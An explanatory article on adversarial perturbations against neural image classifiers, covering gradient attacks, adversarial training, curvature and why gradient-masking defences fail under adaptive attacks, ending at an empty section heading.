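# Gradient Attacks on Defended Image Classifiers and the Limits of Human Detection

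## How can a change too small to notice make an image classifier fail?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets a network's millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In 2013 researchers found that they could alter a correctly classified photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the network would return a wrong label. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input computed to make a network give a wrong answer. Work on defences since then has forced attackers to make larger changes but has not stopped them, for reasons that come down to fairly simple arithmetic.

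### Pictures, scores and gradients

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest change a file can record is 1/255. CIFAR-10, a research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network now known as AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million of these photographs in 1,000 classes. At 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers. Each image is a point in a space of 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, and a perturbation is a short arrow from that point to another.

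The network computes one score per class from this list and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie, so crossing it changes the answer. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how bad an answer is. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

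Training lowers the loss in small steps. A procedure called backpropagation computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The full list of these derivatives is the gradient, and moving every weight slightly against its derivative brings the loss down. Nothing in the calculation is peculiar to weights. The loss depends on the pixel values too, and if backpropagation continues one stage further, through the first layer to the image, it yields the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. This is the input gradient. An attacker holds the weights fixed, moves the pixels instead, and goes uphill:

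- Training: new weights = old weights − step × gradient with respect to the weights
- Attack: new image = old image + step × gradient with respect to the pixels

A gradient attack follows the input gradient to search for an adversarial perturbation. It requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is called white-box. Most research on defences assumes a white-box attacker, even though this is generous to the attacker, because a defence that depends on secret weights fails once they leak.

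A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives an L-infinity size of 1/255 and an L2 size of about 55/255. Changing only one value by 55/255 gives about the same L2 size but an L-infinity size 55 times larger. The attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed in a stated norm.

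### The discovery and the sign attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that would make the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for neural networks in general, so they used a standard gradient-based optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss measured against the wrong label. They searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced the wrong label.

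The method worked on every network tested. It made AlexNet label pictures "ostrich" that it had previously classified correctly, with an average change of 0.0065 per value (a root mean square over 64 images), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey values each, perturbations averaging 0.065 per value reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than four times as strong caused errors on only 4.3% of images.

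Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial images sit in improbable pockets scattered densely among the normal ones, rather as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Their own experiments contained a hint of something simpler, because plain linear classifiers, which only multiply each pixel by a weight and add up, failed at perturbations of about the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took up that hint. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and they derived from this an attack that needs only one gradient computation:

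x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓL the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by exactly ε. If the loss is linear, this change raises it as much as an L-infinity budget allows, because the budget lets each value change by up to ε regardless of the others. The paper calls this attack the fast gradient sign method.

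With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people still read the digits easily because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. On ImageNet, a change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed how GoogLeNet, a well-known network, classified the picture they printed.

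### A linear example

The whole effect appears in a classifier simple enough to check by hand. Suppose it separates cats from dogs in images of CIFAR-10 size. It multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and that a cat picture scores 3. The standard (logistic) conversion turns that score into a 95% probability of "cat".

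The attacker wants the score to fall. Where the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the pixel value by ε, and where it is negative, raises it by ε. (Assume that no value is so near 0 or 1 that it cannot move.) Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × ε, which is next to nothing, but all 3,072 changes push the same way:

total fall = 3,072 × 0.05 × ε = 153.6 × ε

The score reaches zero, the decision boundary, at ε = 3/153.6 ≈ 0.0195, a change of about five brightness steps out of 255 in each value. At ε = 8/255, the score is −1.8 and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 86%.

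If a coin toss decides the direction of each change and the size stays at 5/255, about half of the changes raise the score and the other half lower it, so they mostly cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, so the score moves by about √3,072 × 0.05 × 0.0195 ≈ 0.05 and stays at about 3. For random signs to typically move the score by 3, each value would have to change by about 1.08, which is more than the entire range from black to white.

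The attacker's advantage over random noise is therefore n/√n = √n, where n is the number of inputs. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet image. A classifier can be reliable on noisy photographs and still fail under attack because noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose.

### The distance to a boundary

The same reasoning gives the exact distance from any image to a linear boundary. In the example the attacker had to remove a score margin of 3, and each unit of ε removed 153.6, the sum of the absolute weights. So the distance was the margin divided by that sum, which is the L1 norm of the weights. If the budget is in L2, the most efficient arrow points straight at the boundary, along the weights themselves, and a unit of length removes an amount equal to the weights' L2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*,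 gave the rule for both cases and those between:

distance to the boundary = score margin ÷ dual norm of the weights

The dual norm is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can produce. It is the L1 norm of the weights for L-infinity perturbations and the L2 norm for L2 perturbations. More generally, for Lp perturbations it is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A perturbation of size ε can change the score by at most ε times the dual norm, and a well-aimed one reaches that limit, so the smallest ε that reduces the margin to zero is the margin divided by the dual norm. For the cat picture, the L2 distance is 3 ÷ (0.05 × √3,072) ≈ 1.08.

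With more than two classes, a boundary separates the current class from each of the others. For each boundary, the margin is the current class's score minus the other class's, and the weights are the difference between the two classes' weights. The distance is measured to the nearest boundary.

A wider margin or a smaller dual norm can increase this distance, but a wider margin helps only if the norm does not grow in proportion. For example, multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten leaves the distance unchanged, because the margin and the norm both grow tenfold. A high score alone therefore does not protect the classifier.

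### Do real networks behave this way?

Real networks are not linear, so the formula holds only near a given input, with the input gradient replacing the weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. In the paper's experiments, this first-order term outweighed the higher-order terms, and average gradient size correlated closely with vulnerability.

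Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the 2014 claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that the damage grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. That would be true if the weights stayed the same size, but designers normally set a network's starting weights in proportion to 1/√n, to keep the signals inside the network at a steady strength. The damage then grows only as √n. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a cat classifier scaled up to that size would have weights one seventh as large and be seven times as vulnerable. With the same margin of 3, a change of about 0.7/255 per value would reach the boundary, which is less than the smallest step an image file can record. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for networks at the start of training. They observed that it persisted after training, though strong penalties on the gradient weakened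 it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that noise in a random direction must be about √n times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change an image's classification, where n is the number of input dimensions. The proof assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat near the image. Their theorem also implies that an attacker limited to m randomly chosen directions should need a perturbation √(n/m) times the minimum. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 images each. When the attacker could use only 1% of the directions, the theory predicted a perturbation ten times the minimum, and the measured averages were between 4% and 10% above that prediction.

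The linear picture is only an approximation. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its sign-attack version and found that it crossed many pieces, more than lines in random directions tend to cross. This shows that a network is not exactly linear around an image, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the slope keeps pointing the same way on average, because counting creases doesn't measure how sharply the function bends at each one. The approximation is good enough to explain why small adversarial perturbations exist, but one step along the initial gradient will often miss the most effective one.

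### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take several smaller steps and compute the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that rises five steps in a row would end 10/255 above the original, so the projection sets it back to 8/255 above. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection scales the total change down to length ε if it is longer. Implementations also keep every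 value between 0 and 1.

A network's loss has many separate peaks, so PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Budgets and standard tests

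A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within a stated budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable even for very small networks. Published figures therefore come from running attacks, and they are upper limits because a better attack can only lower them.

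RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses fixed perturbation budgets taken from earlier work. The budgets are meant to allow only changes that leave an image's true label the same. Experiments are needed to determine whether people can see those changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, and the cat picture above would count as a failure under it. Undefended networks fail on nearly all other images too. The leaderboard lists a standard network, trained only on unaltered images, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

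*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the scores of 186 robust networks (those hardened by adversarial training or a similar method) on that leaderboard.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
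| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3,072 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 at 224 by 224 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The L2 row is the easier of the two CIFAR-10 tests. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5, which helps explain the higher scores in the L2 row. Most of these networks resist attacks because of adversarial training, which runs a new attack at every training step and teaches the network to give the attacked images their original labels.

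## Why does an adversarially trained network still give an attacker useful gradients?

Adversarial training changes only a network's weights. The network is still differentiable, so an attacker can still compute the gradient of its scores with respect to the pixels. The training does affect how much each step along the gradient changes the scores, and how far the attacker has to move the image to reach the decision boundary.

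### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights θ fixed, find the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose weights for which even this worst loss is low. If the worst loss were close to zero on every image, no perturbation within the budget would work. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between rough solutions to both:

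1. Take a batch of training images and give each a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run PGD against the current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a little against this gradient, throw the attacked images away and take the next batch.

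Seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights make each update about eight times as expensive as an ordinary one.

The third step treats the attacked images as fixed, even though new weights would require a new attack. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this. It implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

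The attack used in training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on one-step sign attacks. It classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 90.3% of unaltered images and 0.0% under PGD. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step attack produces. The same architecture trained on PGD images reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Network size also mattered, as some very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

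### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the unaltered image wrong already, or it gets it right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of failure its own term in the loss:

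loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the unaltered image, and x′ is any image within the budget. The first term rewards correct predictions on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between f(x) and f(x′) and does not use the label. The inner attack therefore searches for the x′ that makes this difference largest. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x the two predictions are identical and the gradient of their difference is zero.

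The weight 1/λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. With a small CIFAR-10 network and a perturbation budget of about 8/255, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0% under the same attack. Later defences have been more accurate under attack.

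### Why the derivatives remain

Both methods compute input gradients at every training update, because the inner attack follows them. The defender therefore runs the attacker's algorithm thousands of times during training, and an attacker can still run it on the trained network. A network without usable gradients could not have been trained this way.

The kinks in the network don't prevent an attacker from computing useful gradients. The most common nonlinear step, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below, and it has no slope exactly at zero. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that such points have measure zero, which means that an image practically never lands on one. If it did, the software would return one of the two slopes. Training works even though the gradients used to update the weights pass through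 the same kinks.

A more serious concern is that an attack may cross many linear pieces. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so these crossings hinder the attack only if the gradient changes a lot from one piece to the next. Adversarial training makes those changes smaller.

### A smaller gradient

Putting the first-order estimate of an attack's damage, ε times the dual norm of the input gradient, into the min-max objective gives:

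worst loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε · (dual norm of ∇ₓL)

Training on attacked images is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. For an L-infinity budget, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. If training cuts the sum to a third of its original value, a small step of the same size raises the loss by a third as much.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a version of this for training on equal parts unaltered and attacked images, where the penalty has weight ε/2. They also tested it by training CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of attack and with explicit gradient penalties. Networks trained with only a gradient penalty and no attacked images reached nearly the same combinations of accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained with PGD. However, the test attacks were small (0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255),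 and a first-order argument becomes less reliable as attacks get larger. The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, so part of the benefit did not carry over to new images.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) compared the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel value, across defences. On CIFAR-10 test images, adversarial training alone reduced the Jacobian's norm by a factor of three at most. Adding an explicit penalty on the loss's slope brought the reduction to a factor of ten.

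### A smaller margin

The distance to the decision boundary is the score margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient, so a smaller gradient does not increase that distance if the margin shrinks in proportion. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses "class margin" for the gap between scores and "input margin" for the distance an attacker has to cover in pixel space.

Adversarial training shrinks class margins. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) also found lower confidence in a range of adversarially trained networks, even on unaltered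 images, though the choice of activation function and other components also affected it.

The loss function explains much of this, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 4.6 if the correct label gets a probability of 1%, but only 1.2 if it gets 30%. A network that cannot classify every attacked image correctly can therefore lower its overall loss by giving moderate scores. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, reached a similar conclusion from the first-order formula, in which the gradient penalty discourages both very high and very low probabilities.

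The linear cat classifier from the previous section shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a hardened version is 65% confident and its decision boundary lies 8/255 from the image. With two classes, 65% confidence means a margin of ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62, so the dual norm of its weights is 0.62 ÷ (8/255) ≈ 19.7.

| | Standard classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "cat" | 95% | 65% |
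| Score margin | 3 | 0.62 |
| Dual norm of the weights | 153.6 | 19.7 |
| Distance to the boundary (L-infinity) | 5/255 | 8/255 |
| Loss on the unaltered image | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Loss after the best attack at 8/255 | 1.97 | 0.69 |

The slope fell almost eightfold, but the distance to the boundary grew only 1.6 times because the margin also fell, by nearly fivefold. If the margin had stayed at 3, the boundary would have moved out to about 39/255. The last two rows show why ordinary training leads to the first classifier and adversarial training to the second.

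This calculation uses the slope of the score margin, and the slope of the loss can give a different impression. For two classes, the loss gradient equals the score gradient multiplied by one minus the confidence, so a very confident network can have a small loss gradient because its loss is already near zero. On the unaltered cat picture, the dual norm of the loss gradient is nearly the same for both classifiers, at 7.3 for the standard one and 6.9 for the hardened one.

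With ten classes, the margin over the runner-up depends on both the confidence and how the remaining probability is divided. At 65% confidence, the margin is 0.62 if the runner-up has all the remaining probability and 2.8 if the other nine classes share it equally. At 95%, it ranges from 2.9 to 5.1. The robust network has the smaller margin under either assumption, but the table shows the most severe case.

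If the cat classifier's slope had fallen only threefold and its margin had fallen to 0.62, the boundary would have been closer to the image than before, at about 3/255. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in real networks, so something besides the slope at the unaltered image probably contributes to the increase in distance.

### A smoother loss

That something is curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the image moves. If the loss curves upwards, it gets steeper as the attack proceeds, and the boundary is closer than the initial gradient suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived bounds on the minimum L2 perturbation, assuming that the loss near an image is well approximated by a quadratic function. The lower bound is

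(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

where g is the length of the loss gradient, c the rise in loss needed to change the answer and ν the largest curvature in any direction. With g = 1 and c = 1, a loss with almost no curvature puts the boundary at a distance of at least 1. With ν = 4, the bound drops to 0.5, although the gradient at the starting image is the same. When the gradient points along the most curved direction, the bound is the exact distance.

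The researchers then took a standard CIFAR-10 network and trained it for a further 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on attacked images. To measure curvature, they compared gradients at nearby points instead of differentiating twice, because within a single linear piece of a ReLU network the second derivatives of the scores are exactly zero. At 100 random test images, curvature was much lower after the extra training. They also recorded accuracy under increasingly thorough attacks with a budget of 4/255:

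| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Against the standard network, a one-step attack left 38% of images correctly classified and a 20-step attack left almost none, so the first gradient was a poor guide to the later steps. After the extra training, 20 steps lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points more than one step did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called it somewhat paradoxical that the robust network resists more attacks, yet simple attacks do about as well against it as complex ones.

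Researchers trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no attacked images to test whether smoothness causes robustness or merely accompanies it. Under PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, a small network trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for standard training. A wide network kept 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Low curvature thus accounts for most of the gain in these networks, but perhaps not all of it.

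Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a related penalty that makes the loss nearly linear around each training image. Their network kept 47% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong white-box attack with a budget of 4/255. They contrasted it with networks trained against weak attacks, where the loss can become so irregular that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations still exist.

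### Gradients that resemble objects

When each pixel is coloured by its derivative, the input gradient of a standard network looks like random noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible features of the object. They only scaled and clipped the gradients for display.

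Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.314 in training and 4.7 in these attacks. Attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original pictures, while attacks on robust networks produced pictures that often looked like members of another class. They concluded that the robustness of these networks does not come from gradients that are unsuitable for attacks. Helland and VanHoudnos showed the same contrast by pushing a picture of a bird towards "ship". As the budget grew, a ship gradually appeared in the picture for the robust network, while the attack on the standard network produced a noisy bird.

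Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, warned against judging visualisations of a network's decisions by appearance, because some methods produce sharp pictures merely by partly reconstructing the input, regardless of the decision. So, on three datasets, they trained a generative model to reconstruct natural images and measured how far each attacked image lay from its reconstruction. Attacked images made for robust networks lay closer to their reconstructions than those made for standard networks, and closer still when the network had trained against a larger attack budget. They also blanked out the CIFAR-10 pixels ranked most important by the gradient and trained a new network on what was left. The new network generally lost more accuracy when the ranking came from a network trained against stronger attacks, which suggests that those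 gradients picked out informative pixels.

Kim and colleagues conjectured a geometric explanation for this. Natural images vary a lot in some directions, such as the shape of an animal's head, and hardly at all in others, such as a faint checkerboard of single pixels. A standard network's boundary may lean along the directions with little variation, so a tiny, meaningless step crosses it. Adversarial training would straighten the boundary, and the shortest way across would then run from one class of natural images towards the other. They tested this directly only on two clouds of points in a plane.

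If the conjecture is right, it explains how a gradient can be more reliable for an attacker and still require a larger perturbation. The gradient is reliable because the loss is smooth, so the initial direction remains useful further from the starting image. The perturbation must be larger because the gradient now points along directions in which a cat and a dog differ greatly, and the attacker has to cover much of that difference.

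### Existence, success and distance

Showing that an attacker can fool the network with a tiny change takes much more evidence than showing that the network has gradients.

A network has input gradients because of how it computes its scores, but having them does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. For example, a network that gives every image the same label also has input gradients, yet no attack can change that label.

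Adversarial training can shape the loss so that following the gradient doesn't lead to a wrong answer, even at large distances. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had become a threshold that sets all sufficiently dark pixels to zero. Small changes to those pixels then have no effect, so their derivatives are zero. PGD failed against this network even with L2 budgets as large as 4.5, but an attack that used only the network's answers, not its gradients, showed that it was far more fragile than the PGD results suggested. The thresholds weren't designed to hide gradients, although some defences hide them deliberately. The CIFAR-10 network showed no such problem, and its accuracy under PGD declined smoothly as the budget grew.

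The distance at which an attack succeeds has to be measured separately. A large enough perturbation can turn a picture of a cat into a recognisable picture of a dog, and the classifier should then change its answer, so an attack's success at that distance is not a fault in the classifier. The wide network still classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The attacker had a gradient to follow on those images too, but needed a larger perturbation to succeed.

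## Can a defence work by hiding or breaking the gradient?

A defender who cannot move the decision boundary further away can try to stop the attacker from finding it. PGD needs a gradient that points roughly towards a wrong answer. If the gradient is missing, random or close to zero, PGD fails and the measured robust accuracy goes up, even though all the same adversarial perturbations still exist. This is called gradient masking, and many published defences turned out to rely on it, often without their designers knowing.

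### Three ways to spoil a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design. A network can also develop masking during training, as the CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks did. The paper distinguishes three types of obfuscated gradients.

A gradient is called shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slightly brighter pixel usually gets the same code, so the derivative is zero at most values and undefined at the few where the code jumps.

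Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defence enlarged each ImageNet picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger black frame. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the classifier uses a different one.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, each time on the previous output. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor per pass. Over 100 passes, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend, a defence of this type, used a generative model (a network that learns which images are probable) to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby before classifying it.

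Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading one in machine learning, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, within the budgets that the designers had chosen. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. Four of the results, all at about 8/255 in L-infinity, were:

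| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The 30% in the second row is lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The designers trained the second-row network against an attack that their own encoding had weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

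### Why masking fails

Suppose the defender of the linear cat classifier rounds its score to the nearest tenth. The score now changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move. But a change of 8/255 in each pixel value still makes the classifier label the image "dog", and the attacker has several other ways to find that perturbation.

An attacker can get around a broken gradient by replacing the part that breaks it with a smooth approximation. If the defence rounds a score, the attacker can differentiate the unrounded score. Athalye and colleagues generalised this idea by running the real defence to get its output, but computing derivatives through a similar function whose derivatives are useful. A defence that cleans up images returns nearly the same image it received, so computing derivatives as if it made no change can work well enough. The resulting gradients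 are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Against a randomised defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. This works because a randomised classifier is only useful if it recognises a cat on most draws, so the draws must have a lot in common, and the average keeps what they share. Against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step to reduce accuracy to 0%.

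Perturbations computed on one network can also fool another. Images perturbed to fool an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy of the table's thermometer network to 67%, whereas the designers' direct attack had left it at 80%. This method is less dependable than the others. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. They work much better when the perturbations are computed on a near copy of the defended network that leaves out the part that spoils the gradient.

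Finally, an attacker can work without derivatives by trying small changes to the image and observing the effect on the scores or labels, though this takes many more runs of the classifier. None of these methods would work if the defence had really moved the boundary beyond the budget, because no perturbation within the budget would change the label.

### Warning signs

Some attacks should never do better than others, so masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs:

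| Sign | What it shows |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat repeated ones | The repeated attack has probably got stuck at a low peak of the loss, since it should be the stronger of the two |
| Attackers without the weights beat white-box attackers | The gradients are misleading, because the white-box attacker has all the other's information as well |
| Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited | The attack is too weak, because an attacker with no limit could swap in a picture of something else |
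| Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations that gradient attacks miss | The gradient attack is overlooking perturbations within the budget, although random search is far less efficient |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The attack is not using the extra room, which includes everything the smaller budget allowed |

Tramèr and colleagues found the third sign in the published tests of a classifier built on generative models. Attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 had failed to reduce its accuracy on MNIST digits to zero. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square, and whatever label the classifier gives that square is correct for at most one of the ten digits.

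A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs, so Athalye and colleagues also called for adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker knows how the finished defence works and designs an attack against it, limited only by the stated budget and level of access.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defences tested them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and defeated all of them with existing techniques. Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, yet "defenses are failing in just the same way as before".

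One of the thirteen defences masked gradients on purpose. Its designers replaced the ReLU with a rule called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. Tramèr and colleagues saw such jumps from changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. Because the gradient on one plateau can't be used to predict the loss on the next, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood from 20,000 random perturbations. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of a version with adversarial training from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the new rule.

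Other failures depended more on the attacker's objective than on the gradient. One detector added noise to each image and checked how much the classifier's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacked images. But it was picking up peculiarities of standard attacks, which produce images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusual confidence. When Tramèr and colleagues searched for attacked images whose scores resembled those of ordinary pictures, every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught none.

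Randomness can also hurt a defender directly. The generative classifier mentioned above misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could therefore submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

Carlini gave three reasons why such defences kept passing peer review. Defences are hard to test well. Each major conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, more than expert reviewers could cover. And researchers who break their own defence after six months of work have nothing to publish.

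### The multi-resolution ensemble

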